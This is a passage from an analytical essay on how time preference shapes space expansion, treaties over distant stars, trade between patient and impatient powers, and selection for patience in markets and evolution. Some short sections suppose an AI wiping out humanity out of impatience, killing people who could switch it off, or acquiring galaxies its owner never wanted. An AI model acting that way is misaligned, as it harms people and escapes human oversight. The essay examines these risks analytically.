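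The model assumes, however, that punishment can take away most of what a cheat would gain in future. If a cheat has launched a fleet that nobody can catch, the fleet will still reach the stars even if rivals end trade with the cheat or destroy its home. Suppose the launching power would lose 2 units a year forever if the peace ended. At a discount rate of d, the present value of that loss is 2/d. Halving the discount rate doubles the loss but multiplies the value of cubic expansion by sixteen. As a power becomes more patient, the temptation to cheat therefore grows faster than the deterrent, at least until the power already wants everything within reach. Patience should help rivals share the Moon or the asteroids, where they can still punish cheats, but it could make an agreement about distant stars harder to keep.

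Rivals could still punish a launch by launching their own probes. If each power kept loaded probes ready and watched the other's launch sites, it could respond within days. The cheat would then have too little time to fortify much, and the two would end up sharing or fighting over the stars as if neither had cheated. This could deter a launch, but a false alarm could start the race that both sides were trying to avoid, just as one could start a war between powers that keep nuclear missiles on alert.

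Distance also limits verification. Ord notes that anything sent beyond half the distance light can reach can never return or report back. About seven-eighths of the reachable volume lies beyond that distance, so nobody at home could find out whether colonists there had kept a treaty.

### Dividing the stars before launch

Two equally patient rivals could divide the sky in half, with about 10 billion reachable galaxies each. In the contest model, this would leave each of them twice as well off as a race would. The best time to enforce the division is before the probes leave, while all the factories and launchers are still in the Solar System and inspectors can visit them.

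The agreement would last only if the probes kept to it after launch. Each power could inspect the other's probe designs to check that those probes would stay on their own side of the boundary. Or the powers could launch a joint fleet, run by AI systems that both sides had examined, to settle each star and divide it by an agreed rule. In either case, inspectors would need to know an AI system's actual goals, which they cannot determine from training scores. They would also have to find every launcher. A small probe could leave from a mine on a remote asteroid, and one undetected self-replicating probe could in principle claim as much territory as a fleet.

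States could start with a simpler rule that allowed missions beyond the Solar System only with broad international consent. This would give them time to negotiate who owns what. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he had reasonable hope that the great powers would avoid expanding as fast as possible if doing so were dangerous. He saw military fear as the main obstacle, because a government that wanted to slow down for safety would worry about what others might do if they didn't slow down too. Agreements that limited the military advantage from rapid growth could make a large slowdown possible.

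While each power thought it might fall behind, both could prefer a guaranteed half of space to a gamble on all of it. Once one was a year ahead, with 4,096 times its rival's industry, it would have little reason to accept half. An impatient power might accept far less than half, or sell its share for something it could use sooner.

### Claiming early and using late

Taking matter and using it are separate decisions, and an actor can be in a hurry to do one but not the other. A patient actor with rivals needs to claim stars before its rivals do. It may have no urgent use for those stars, and there might even be a physical reason to leave them unused for a very long time.

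Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković call this long wait aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation. Their reasoning starts from Landauer's principle, that the least energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature. The universe's background radiation is now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and cools as space expands. In 500 billion years, Ord writes, it should be about a trillionth as warm, so the same store of energy could in principle erase a trillion times as many bits. After about 1.4 trillion years the cooling would stop at around 10⁻³⁰ degrees. An actor that wanted as much computation as possible would therefore claim matter now, store it and start computing in the far future.

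Only an exceptionally patient actor would wait for the universe to cool before computing. In the long run, the background temperature halves every 12 billion years or so, so the amount of computing possible per unit of energy grows by about one part in 17 billion a year. An actor whose discount rate and hazard rate add up to more than that should compute sooner. Even an actor that discounted the future by only one part in a billion a year would have no reason to wait.

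Ord cautions that other limits might apply long before computers got that cold, since hardware that works reliably at such temperatures may be impossible to build. He also notes that Bennett and colleagues objected to the whole strategy in 2019, arguing that a computer doesn't have to release its waste entropy, or disorder, into the background radiation. It can transfer the disorder to the enormous systems in the universe that are still far from their maximum entropy, at a rate of one bit for each bit it erases, whatever the background temperature. Waiting therefore gains nothing while such systems remain. The objection removes the physical reason to delay, but it doesn't weaken the motive for claiming matter early, since an actor that plans to compute at once also needs to reach the matter before its rivals.

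An actor that could collect energy from matter falling into black holes could wait billions of years without using its stars' light and still have nearly all of its potential supply. According to Ord, stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter spiraling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy.

A claim to stars not yet in use would also be hard to detect. Ord points out that a civilization that delayed visible activity in each galaxy could spread without distant observers noticing, and would lose little by waiting if it was patient. An inspector looking for dimmed stars or waste heat might conclude that a rival was respecting a treaty when its probes had already taken stars across the boundary. The claimant would still have to guard its stars, although after about 150 billion years rivals in other groups of galaxies could no longer reach it.

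## What would impatient actors compete for, and could they trade with patient ones?

An impatient actor wants things that yield benefits soon. If an energy source yields the same amount every year forever, an actor that discounts at 5% a year gets 99% of the value it places on the source in a little over 90 years. At 20% a year, this takes about 25 years. Such actors would compete for power stations, data centres, accessible minerals and control of the governments that tax and regulate them.

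Impatient actors would also prefer working assets to ones they had to build. At a discount rate of 20%, a power station that takes ten years to build is worth about 16% as much as one that already works. An impatient state therefore has more reason than a patient one to seize its neighbour's power station instead of building its own.

### Raids and wars

Impatience weakens the usual deterrents. Suppose a state could gain 10 by seizing a rival's chip factories, but would then lose 1 a year in trade for ever. At a discount rate of 5%, the lost trade has a present value of 20, so the state leaves the factories alone. At 20%, the present value is only 5, so the state attacks.

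But the losses from a major war come first and most of the gains come later, so war can also be an investment that only a patient actor would make. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) model two sides that divide a prize every year and must keep spending on arms to hold their shares. A war destroys part of one year's prize, but the winner takes the whole prize in every later year and no longer needs to arm.

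If the two sides together spend E a year on arms and a war would destroy D, then at a discount rate of r, continuing to arm has a present cost of E/r. War is the better gamble if this exceeds D, so they fight when their discount rate is below E/D. Suppose the prize is the whole output of two states that spend 2.5% of it on arms, roughly the average for countries in 2007. If a war would destroy half a year's output, they fight at any discount rate below 5%. If AI-run weapons made war so quick and precise that it destroyed only 1% of a year's output, the threshold would rise to 250%, and even very impatient states would fight.

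McBride and Skaperdas tested the idea on 72 students, who chose between splitting 100 points and a coin flip that destroyed 30 of them but gave the winner everything in any later rounds. Each side also spent 30 points a round on arms until somebody won. When there were no later rounds, the students chose conflict 27% of the time. This rose to 63% when each round had a 50% chance of leading to another, and to 66% when the chance was 75%. The students mostly chose the option with the higher expected score. With no later rounds, that was splitting, at 20 points to 5, and with a 75% chance of another round it was conflict, at 155 to 80. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to these incentives, but real victories are seldom so final, and winners often have to keep paying for an army of occupation.

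Patience can also make a declining power more dangerous. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, cites the observation that the more such a power cares about the future, the more reason it has to fight now. The same concern helps rivals cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly. A sufficiently impatient state would hardly mind if it expected a rival's AI to overtake its own in twenty years. Impatience should therefore make quick raids more common and expensive wars of conquest rarer.

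A deadline can shorten an actor's future without changing its time preference. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a now-or-never deadline. It may have become less restrained because it had little future left to protect. But a deadline also makes a defeat final, which could lead a patient player to escalate too, so the result doesn't show how patient the model was.

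### Would an AI in a hurry spare people?

A superintelligent AI might place some small value on human survival and still wipe us out because it was impatient. Its fastest way to expand its industry might use up the Earth's surface and everything living there. Suppose sparing people would delay everything else the AI wanted by a year. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the delay would reduce the value of its other plans by about 5%, so it would wait only if it valued human survival more than that. If the rate were one part in a billion a year and the AI had no rivals, it would wait even if it valued human survival only slightly more than a billionth as much as its other plans.

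One reply is that the delay could be much shorter than a year. Nearly all of the Sun's light misses Earth, and an AI could soon move its factories to the Moon or the asteroids. A week's delay would reduce the value the impatient AI gets by only about 0.1%. People spend some of their wealth preserving endangered species, and a similar fraction of an AI's resources could be enough to preserve us.

Another reply is that the AI could record human minds and genes, use the Earth, and restore humanity later. This would kill the people now alive, and an impatient AI would have little reason to carry out the restoration. At a discount rate of 5% a year, restoring humanity in 200 years is worth about 1/17,000 as much as restoring it today. Both replies also depend on the AI caring about people, which patience alone would not bring about.

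Goetz also saw a danger in patience. An AI that cared enormously about the distant future might kill most people because they could threaten it during a risky transition, and one that ignored the distant future would not have that motive. This seems right if the threat is decades away, but people who might switch an AI off tomorrow also threaten an impatient AI's plans. And if a patient AI had rivals, it would lose far more than a billionth by waiting while they grew.

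### Impatient actors that expand anyway

An impatient actor could still have reason to expand into space. Suppose self-copying machines double in number every year, so that after 31 years they can collect the Sun's whole output, about two billion times the sunlight Earth receives. An actor that discounts at 50% a year would value a unit of energy then at about 1/290,000 of a unit today, but the Sun's whole output would still be worth about 7,000 times as much to it as Earth's sunlight is now. If the actor is resource-hungry, it should keep reinvesting until growth falls below its discount rate. With yearly doubling, only a discount rate above 100% would stop it from starting.

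The nearest stars could be worth having even to an impatient actor, because launching probes might take so little energy. With a perfectly efficient launcher, sending a one-tonne probe at a tenth of light speed takes about a billionth of a second of the Sun's output. If fuel and waste raise that a thousandfold, it takes a millionth of a second. Suppose the probe reaches a Sun-like star, and all of the star's energy is in use 75 years after launch. To an actor that discounts at 20% a year, one year of that star's output is worth about 36 seconds of the Sun's output today, which is tens of millions of times the energy used for the launch. If building up industry takes the same 31 years at each star, the actor would want stars up to about 15 light years away.

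The calculation assumes that the actor already controls the Sun's output, that nobody contests the star, and that the actor values energy used there as much as energy used at home. An actor that gives no weight to anything after fifty years would still send nothing. But a high discount rate only limits how much an actor will give up for a star, so even quite impatient actors will make a tiny sacrifice to get one.

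A short-sighted state may also expand to defend itself. *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay about dividing the cosmos between different values, acknowledges that the desire for status could have the same effect. If everything near home is taken, someone who wants to own more than a neighbour has to go further away. The essay gives two reasons to expect less of this than one might fear. People usually show off wealth with expensive things, and distant stars would be cheap. Rivals for status also have a reason to agree on limits, since they could all spend heavily and end up with the same ranking.

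An impatient owner might also expand by accident. If the owner told an AI system to make as much money as possible and never said when to stop, the system could try to acquire other galaxies even though the owner did not want them.

### Trading near for far

Impatient actors who stay close to home could make good trading partners for patient ones. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* defines moral trade as an exchange between people with different moral views that leaves both sides feeling that the world is better or that they have met their obligations more fully. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) lists differences in pure time preference among the reasons for trade that would remain even in a technologically mature society. In its example, a majority with fairly ordinary values takes the Milky Way, a minority that wants as much wellbeing as possible takes every other reachable galaxy,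 and each group gets nearly everything it wants.

Suppose one power discounts at 5% a year and the other at 0.01%, and both are resource-hungry. Each owns half of the Sun's output and has a recognised claim to half of a group of distant stars. For simplicity, every star yields as much as the Sun, but only after a delay of t years. The impatient power would give up as many as e^(0.05t) distant stars for the whole output of the Sun, while the patient one would trade away that output for as few as e^(0.0001t).

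| Delay before the stars yield anything | Fewest stars the patient power would accept for one Sun | Most stars the impatient power would give for one Sun |
|---|---|---|
| 42 years | 1.004 | 8 |
| 100 years | 1.01 | 148 |
| 1,000 years | 1.1 | 5 × 10²¹ |

Any exchange rate between the two limits leaves both better off. If there are 10,000 stars with a delay of 1,000 years, the patient power could swap its half of the Sun for the other side's 5,000 stars. The impatient power would then own the whole Sun and lose nothing it could notice, and the patient power would roughly double the value of its holdings. *Stratified Utopia* gets a similar result from a bargain in which each side values its favoured resources 100 times as much as the other kind. An equal split of everything is worth 50.5 to each side, and a full swap is worth 100.

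The price of distant claims depends on how many patient powers are buying. A single patient power could buy them from impatient states for almost nothing, but two would bid against each other and might give the impatient states much of their own property near home.

### Patient philanthropy

A small version of this trade already exists in charitable giving. In 2020 Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations, was considering a fund that might stay invested for centuries or millennia. One reason it gave was that impatient people give up future resources for relatively little now (Founders Pledge, 2020). *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (RPTP stands for "rate of pure time preference") explains how a donor could benefit. Investors are impatient, so part of the interest they earn is a reward for putting up with delay. If they were perfectly patient,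 a donor would gain nothing by waiting, because at an interest rate of 7%, a unit of wellbeing would also cost about 7% more next year. If the reward for delay made up 2 percentage points of the interest rate, a donor who did not mind waiting could buy about 2.7 times as much wellbeing after fifty years.

The reward may be smaller than this. One reader of the Founders Pledge proposal objected that risk-free investments have typically returned between −1% and 2% in real terms, and that the higher return on shares pays people for taking risks, whether or not they are patient. Founders Pledge listed expropriation and changes in a fund's values as dangers. Its readers gave examples of long-lived funds. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent to young tradesmen and invested for up to 200 years. By 1990 Boston's fund held more than $5 million and Philadelphia's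 $2.3 million. The Ford Foundation also grew enormously, but liberals came to control it, although Henry Ford was an arch-conservative.

Waiting may also override the wishes of the people a donor wants to help. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion directly to poor people who invest it at 7% a year. After a century, the money would grow to more than $8 trillion without a patient foundation's help. If the recipients preferred to spend it now, a donor who waited would deny them that choice. Selling distant stars raises a different problem of consent, because the sellers' descendants would lose the stars without having agreed to the price.

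*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models funders who support the same cause but have different discount rates. In the simplest cases, the patient funders spend nothing early and the impatient ones spend nothing later, much as the impatient power above takes what is near and the patient one takes what is far. The impatient funders also benefit from moving first, because they can spend on what they want now and leave the patient ones to pay for later years. If both powers relied on a shared defence against asteroids, the patient one would do well to settle who pays for it before handing over its half of the Sun.

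### How the bargain could fail

A patient power cannot sell everything nearby, because it needs energy and factories to launch its probes. This would matter little once it had access to the Sun's full output, since probes to 10,000 stars would use about a hundredth of a second of that output at the launch energies given above. Trade would be harder earlier, while industry was still small and doubling. Both powers would then want to reinvest nearly everything, even the impatient one, because growth would far exceed 5% a year. They would therefore have little reason to trade and strong reason to fight over who controlled the factories.

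The impatient power also gets what it bargained for immediately, while the patient power has to trust that nobody will interfere with its stars for thousands of years. Forethought suggests that superintelligent systems could make iron-clad contracts. *Stratified Utopia* adds that a division could last if holdings are easier to defend than to capture, but it gives only a 30% chance that the division would persist and about 5% that the whole arrangement would come about. One reader thought even that part of the argument was too hopeful about war, which he expected to end with the winner taking everything.

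A lease would be harder to enforce than a sale. The patient power might lease its half of the Sun to the impatient one for a century, which covers nearly all of the value the impatient power places on it, and then take it back. But when the century ended, the impatient power would value the next year's sunlight as much as it had valued the first year's, and it would already have received everything it was promised. Similarly, an impatient settler beside a star 100 light years from Earth would want that star immediately, even though it would matter little to an impatient actor on Earth.

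Sellers who want little but want it to last need stronger guarantees than impatient sellers do. A religious community might be content with a single city but want its descendants to worship there in a million years. It could not ignore the chance that a patient buyer that controlled thousands of stars would eventually return to take the Sun. A seller that discounted the future at 5% a year would give that distant risk almost no weight.

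An impatient power could also use threats instead of trade. It might demand payment for not wrecking a patient power's launchers, because the patient power has so much to lose. Forethought warns that, on many moral views, carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value.

Two patient powers have much less to offer each other. If both discount at 0.01% a year, they value a distant star equally, so no price would benefit both. Forethought considers large gains from trade especially unlikely between actors who do not discount and who want resources without limit. Such actors might still trade if they prefer different stars or differ in their attitudes to risk, for example over a galaxy that aliens may already occupy. The number of competitors could also grow, since Forethought notes that very rich people may turn to whichever of their desires is hardest to satisfy. A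 group that would sell its distant claims today might therefore want to keep them later.

Even so, patient owners may want some of the same things. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a hypothetical case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as happy civilizations, and each values the simulations a thousand times as much. Acting alone, they would all choose the simulations. If they all chose the happy civilizations instead, each would get a million galaxies' worth of something valued a thousandth as much, and so end up a thousand times better off. They would need a binding agreement, because each would do slightly better still by breaking it while the others kept it.

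## Do markets and evolution favour patient actors before expansion begins?

An actor needs wealth to launch a fleet of probes or buy someone else's claim to a star, so whoever owns most of the economy when expansion becomes possible will have a large influence on whether it happens. Economists have argued for almost a century that those owners are likely to be patient.

Suppose two people each have £1 million of capital, meaning machines, buildings, shares and other assets that produce income. Each person's capital earns 5% a year. The saver reinvests four-fifths of that income and the spender one-fifth, so their capital grows at 4% and 1% a year.

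| Year | Saver's wealth | Spender's wealth | Saver spends per year | Spender spends per year | Saver's share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1 million | £1 million | £10,000 | £40,000 | 50% |
| 50 | £7.1 million | £1.6 million | £71,000 | £66,000 | 81% |
| 100 | £50.5 million | £2.7 million | £505,000 | £108,000 | 95% |
| 200 | £2.6 billion | £7.3 million | £26 million | £293,000 | 99.7% |

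The saver lives on less than the spender for about 47 years, and on more from then on.

Ramsey's formula, rearranged as g = (r − δ)/η, links these habits to time preference by giving the rate (g) at which an owner chooses to grow its wealth. At a return (r) of 5% and an η of 1, someone with a pure time preference (δ) of 1% chooses growth of 4%, like the saver, and someone with a δ of 4% chooses 1%, like the spender. The choice also depends on η, which measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value to the owner. A perfectly patient owner with an η of 2 chooses growth of only 2.5%, and so falls behind the slightly impatient saver.

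### How thrift turns into ownership

Ramsey guessed in 1928 that society would eventually split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level" (quoted in Stefanski and Trew, 2022, *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*).

The split happens because capital earns less as it accumulates. If one household discounts at 2% a year and another at 5%, both save while capital earns 8%. Their saving adds machines, each a little less useful than the last, so the return falls. When it reaches 5%, the impatient household stops saving, and below 5% it sells its capital to spend more now. The patient household keeps saving until the return settles at 2%, and by then it owns all the capital.

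Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved that if households cannot borrow against their future wages, the most patient household owns all the capital in the economy's steady state. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that, in a version using Ramsey's original mathematics, the economy always reaches this state in finite time.

That time could be very long. If two fortunes grow at annual rates that differ by a tenth of a percentage point, the owner of the faster-growing one needs about 4,600 years to go from half of the total to 99%. Newcomers can also change the outcome. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin add a stream of people who arrive with no wealth, and find that either the most patient still own everything or some less patient people keep a share. In all of these models, the impatient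 keep their wages, however little capital they have.

### Good forecasts

Real investments are uncertain, so an owner can also lose by choosing them badly. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys research on which investors survive, including Blume and Easley's own 1992 result. The investor who ends up with all the wealth saves at least as large a share as anyone else and divides those savings among assets according to the true probability that each will pay.

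Suppose that in each round one of two assets doubles in value and the other becomes worthless, and that the first asset wins 60% of the time. An investor who wants the highest expected return puts everything into the first asset, and has about a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten rounds. An investor who puts 60% into the first and 40% into the second increases their wealth by about 2% a round in the long run. Someone who wrongly thinks the two assets are equally likely to win splits the money evenly, and their wealth never grows. To keep up, that person would need a discount rate about two percentage points lower per round. A patient investor with poor forecasts can therefore end up with less than a less patient one with good forecasts. If everybody used equally good AI advisers, this difference in forecasting would disappear and differences in saving would matter more.

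The result has exceptions. It holds most cleanly in an economy of limited size where people can trade claims on every possible event. Blume and Easley report that attitudes to risk don't affect who survives in the end in such an economy. Where people can't make all those trades, optimists may bid an asset's price so high that well-informed investors sensibly spend their money rather than invest it, and their wealth shrinks. Firms that maximize the discounted value of the dividends they pay have a similar problem, according to work by Dutta and Radner that Blume and Easley describe. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses bankrupts it. A firm that pays its owners less than they would like has a better chance of surviving.

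### Half of one's genes

Stefanski and Trew think selection for patience has already changed whole societies. Global real interest rates fell from 11% or 12% in the fourteenth century to 2% or 3% today, mostly before life expectancy rose. In their model, patient parents have more children and pass on their patience, which can explain most of the decline. They cite evidence that patience varies between people and runs in families. The evidence that patient people have more children is thinner, though it includes a survey of German households. The main model also assumes that children inherit their parents' patience exactly.

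Biologists and economists have also asked what level of patience evolution should produce. Hansson and Stuart (1990) concluded in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* that natural selection would favour individuals who act as if they give every generation equal weight. These individuals would follow the "golden rule" of saving, which allows the highest consumption per person that a society can sustain for ever. Collins (2013) points out in *Natural selection and saving* that people in rich Western countries save much less than this rule requires.

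The anthropologist Alan Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), predicted less patience because he accounted for sexual reproduction. A daughter carries only half of her mother's genes, so he reasoned that a gene for making sacrifices for a daughter can spread only if she gains at least twice what her mother loses. If mother and daughter would be equally well off at the same age, evolution should make people discount by a factor of two per generation, or about 2.4% a year with generations of 28.9 years. At that rate, a benefit a thousand years away would be worth about one 26-billionth as much as the same benefit today.

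In *Evolved Preferences*, the economist Robin Hanson (1997) predicted that the longer horizon of asexual reproduction would win as people found other ways to combine useful information. He expected a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", similar to the investor who wins in Blume and Easley's model. An AI system that copies itself whole passes on all of its goals, so the factor of two disappears.

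However, the factor of two may be wrong even for people. Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, a comment on Rogers's paper, showed that his 2% does not follow from his assumptions. One problem is that his argument gives 2.8% a year for a mother of 25 with a newborn daughter and 2.3% for a mother of 30, and a single interest rate can't equal both. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, built a model in which sexual reproduction could make people more patient. Parents in the model keep more for themselves at their children's expense, so they live longer and have more reason to plan ahead.

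For organisms that reproduce asexually, the basic biological result is that evolution favours a discount rate equal to the death rate plus the population growth rate. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* similarly finds that, in a species with one sex, the natural interest rate for transfers between generations equals the population growth rate. A lineage of AI copies that rarely died and had stopped multiplying would therefore evolve to be extremely patient. For now, though, people decide which models to copy, so models spread because customers and developers like them, regardless of how patient the models are.

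### Why no endowment owns the world

If savings keep compounding, some ancient fund should own everything by now. Hanson gave a famous version of this puzzle in *For Discount Rates* (2008). At a return of 2% a year, money grows about 10¹⁰³-fold in 12,000 years. Even if there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the intended recipients will exist and receive the money, the expected return is about 10¹⁰⁰ times the original sum. Hanson concluded that hardly anyone cares about the distant future, because anyone who did could help it so cheaply.

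Growth would hit physical limits long before 12,000 years had passed, but a fund would need far less time. At 2% a year, $1 million grows to about $400 trillion in 1,000 years, not far from the world's total wealth today. The rest of the economy grows too, so the fund could own everything only if its returns, after tax and spending, beat that growth by two percentage points a year for the whole thousand years.

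Most funds do not last nearly so long. In a LessWrong discussion of Hanson's example, *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* (2013), one reader calculated that a fund with a 0.01% yearly chance of total loss has about a 30% chance of surviving 12,000 years. At 1% a year, the chance is about 4 in 10⁵³. The expected return would still be enormous, because 2% growth exceeds a 1% hazard, but practically every such fund would be gone. The writer Gwern cited an estimate that 99% of organizations last less than a century. That implies a hazard of about 4.5% a year, which would more than cancel the growth.

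Gwern's best evidence was historical. Muslim donors founded a vast number of waqfs, charitable endowments meant to last for ever, and few survive. Wealth also attracts enemies. The Catholic Church owned about a quarter of England before the Crown took its land, and Japanese warlords destroyed Buddhist monasteries that had become military powers. Philip Trammell, the economist who modelled patient and impatient funders, replied that such losses are correlated. Suppose there is a 0.3% chance each year that a conqueror seizes every endowment in a region. Any one fund then has a 5% chance of lasting a thousand years, but all the funds are lost at once, so ten thousand failed waqfs may be little more informative than one. This is a fair statistical point, but it doesn't make any one fund safer.

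The law also hinders such funds. Hanson notes that courts refuse to enforce many kinds of terms in wills, and that governments make charities spend a certain fraction of their capital each year. A fund that earns 5% and has to spend 5% will never grow. Trustees are another weakness. According to Gwern, the estate of the American Wellington R. Burt lost about three-quarters of its real value in almost a century, without any scandal or confiscation. A change of purpose like the Ford Foundation's is also hard to prevent. Gwern observes that a loose charter lets newcomers capture the organization, while a strict one may bind it to a purpose that no longer makes sense.

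These dangers may explain why nations and religions do not become dominant simply by saving. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* (2018), Hanson suggests that they put their long-term effort into winning converts, having children and fighting wars because those gains are harder for their own agents to steal than money. He suspects that cultures have not yet learned to make reliable long-term plans. In *Long Views Are Coming* (2018), he predicts that competition will eventually favour organizations that can make such plans, and proposes freeing some investment funds from human control so that the funds that grow best over the long term win. He has reservations about creating powerful organizations that do not share living people's preferences.

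### When machines replace workers

AI could remove some of these obstacles. An AI trustee would have no heirs to enrich or career to advance, and several copies could audit one another. It might also apply an old charter sensibly to new circumstances, which would ease Gwern's choice between a loose charter and a strict one. These benefits depend on the trustee sharing the founder's goals. AI would help less with legal obstacles, since legislatures could keep their limits on perpetual funds. Automated security could protect a fund from expropriation, but automated armies could also seize it, and most governments would see a fund that owned a tenth of the world as a rival power.

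AI could also take away the wages of impatient people. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that saving has never concentrated wealth without limit because capital needs labour. Extra hammers are of little use without extra workers, so as the rich accumulate hammers, the return on hammers falls and wages rise. If robots can do all the work, each new robot stays useful however many there are, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

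Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is now 0.42 for income in the United States, and the highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They suggest that after full automation the coefficient might settle at about 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. But people would save at different rates, so the highest savers would keep getting further ahead. The rich may also earn higher returns, because some of the best investments are in private companies that small investors can't buy into. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000.

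Wars, spendthrift heirs and new entrepreneurs have broken up large fortunes. Trammell and Patel think AI could end much of this if it makes the world more stable, gives people more control over what they leave to their descendants, or keeps the owners alive. New businesses would not create new fortunes if the entrepreneurs were machines the rich already owned. Introducing their essay, Patel wrote that the descendants of today's "most patient and sophisticated" AI investors would probably end up controlling all the galaxies.

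Several things could prevent this. Trammell and Patel themselves propose a steep global tax on capital. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, told Patel in a 2026 interview that people may pay so much for services that involve a human, such as a doctor delivering a diagnosis in person, that wages keep a large share of income. Trammell thought either outcome was possible but expected spending on such services to stay small, because machines will keep producing new things to buy. This dispute may matter less for expansion into space, because the owners of factories and launchers would decide what to build even if most income went to wages.

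Both sides assume that ownership will still bring control, so that shareholders in a robot factory can decide what it does. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic arguments about AI often depend on unstated assumptions, many of them false, and this is the one that matters most here. If the machines, or whoever commands them, could ignore the shareholders, a century of careful saving would give them no advantage.

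### When haste beats saving

Saving more raises an owner's share of total wealth only slowly, and the economy may grow very fast in the years before expansion. With an η of 1, an owner spends a share of its wealth each year about equal to its δ, whatever the return. Someone who spends 1% therefore gains about 3% a year on someone who spends 4%, whether capital earns 5% or 100%. Over a ten-year boom, the thriftier owner would gain about 35% on the other. If industry were doubling every year, a five-month head start would give about the same advantage. During such a boom, getting the first factories running would matter far more than modest differences in patience.

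A boom would also increase the advantage of wanting ever more resources, and that advantage would be much larger than the advantage of patience. At a return of 100%, the slightly impatient saver with a δ of 1% and an η of 1 chooses growth of 99% a year, while the perfectly patient owner with an η of 2 chooses only 50%. If both start with the same wealth, after ten years the patient owner has about a seventeenth as much as the saver.

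If selection acted directly on AI systems' preferences, fast growth could make them less patient. If a population of copies doubles every year, one copy made today becomes two by next year, so evolution would favour systems that value a copy next year at half as much as a copy now, even if copies never died. The risk of death would lower their patience further, especially if many copies could die at once. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009) shows that shared risks to survival push the evolved discount rate above the sum of population growth and the death rate. Suppose a fault destroys half of a system's copies in one year out of ten. The average death rate is 5% a year, but the lineage's long-run growth falls by as much as if 6.7% died every year. Copies that run the same software in the same few data centres would face many such shared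 risks.

Insecure property favours haste in a more obvious way. If £100 spent on soldiers gave a one-in-five chance of capturing a neighbour's £1,000, the expected return would be £200 at once, while £100 saved at 5% a year would take about fourteen years to reach that amount. Other people would probably also seize most of what a saver built up.

A patient owner that understood its situation could also act this way, building quickly during a boom or arming itself when its neighbours were dangerous, and then go back to saving. An impatient owner would have no similar reason to start saving once the boom ended. The advantages of haste therefore threaten patience mainly where selection shapes fixed habits or tastes, as it did in animals and as training might in AI systems. Systems that came out of a long boom with a high discount rate could keep it for some time after it stopped being useful.

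### Wanting wealth and wanting stars

Selection for saving doesn't necessarily favour actors who want distant stars. Blume and Easley quote the economist Armen Alchian, who wrote in 1950 that a firm's survival depends on its realized profits, whatever the reasoning or motives behind them. A miser who enjoys watching a balance rise, a family that wants to stay the richest in its city, an AI system under orders to grow an endowment and a movement that hopes to fill the Galaxy with happy people might all reinvest 99% of their income. While returns at home are good, they behave alike and grow at the same rate, although only the movement clearly wants the stars.

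Alchian also compared the market to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. Similarly, savers only need to be more patient than their competitors to come out ahead. An owner with a discount rate of 1% would eventually buy out a world of people who discount at 5%, but would still place little value on anything beyond the Sun's neighbourhood.

Differences among very patient actors matter most for expansion, but markets turn them into differences in wealth very slowly. Suppose two actors earn the same returns and have an η of 1, but one discounts at one part in a billion a year, and so wants other galaxies, while the other discounts at 0.01% a year and wants only part of this one. The first would need about 46,000 years to become a hundred times as rich as the second. A century or two of saving before the first launch could put patient owners in charge of the Solar System,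 but would hardly affect which of these two owned more of it.

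## What time preference does an expanding frontier select for?

Saving at home helps decide who can afford the first probes, but wealth at home is of little use to distant colonists, who compete by reaching unclaimed stars first. Hanson wrote in *The Great Filter* that colonists who fly too slowly or stay too long at each stop will end up outnumbered. His 1998 paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models this idea mathematically and works out how the colonists who remain at the frontier would value time.

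### Landing, growing and launching

Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled stars, so each star belongs to the first probe that lands there. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and is the same in every colony. In his model, colonies choose their own strategies, those strategies vary, and descendants tend to inherit them. The wave of colonization has been spreading for so long that any strategy able to pull ahead has already done so.

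Each colony begins when a probe lands and turns local material into industry. After s years, the colony devotes nearly all of that industry to a new generation of probes, which fly a distance x at speed v. Some break down or hit dust on the way. A generation takes s + x/v years, so the lineage advances at an average speed of w = x/(s + x/v).

Suppose a colony takes 20 years to build enough industry to launch one probe. The number it could launch then grows at 10% a year, compounding continuously, for 20 years before growth drops quickly to 2%. Its probes fly at 90% of light speed, and 2% of them fail per light year. The table shows how far the colony could send its probes and still expect one to survive.

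| Years before launch | Probes launched | Distance at which one survives | Years per generation | Speed of the lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.7 | 50 light years | 86 | 0.58 of light speed |
| 40 | 7.4 | 100 light years | 151 | 0.66 of light speed |
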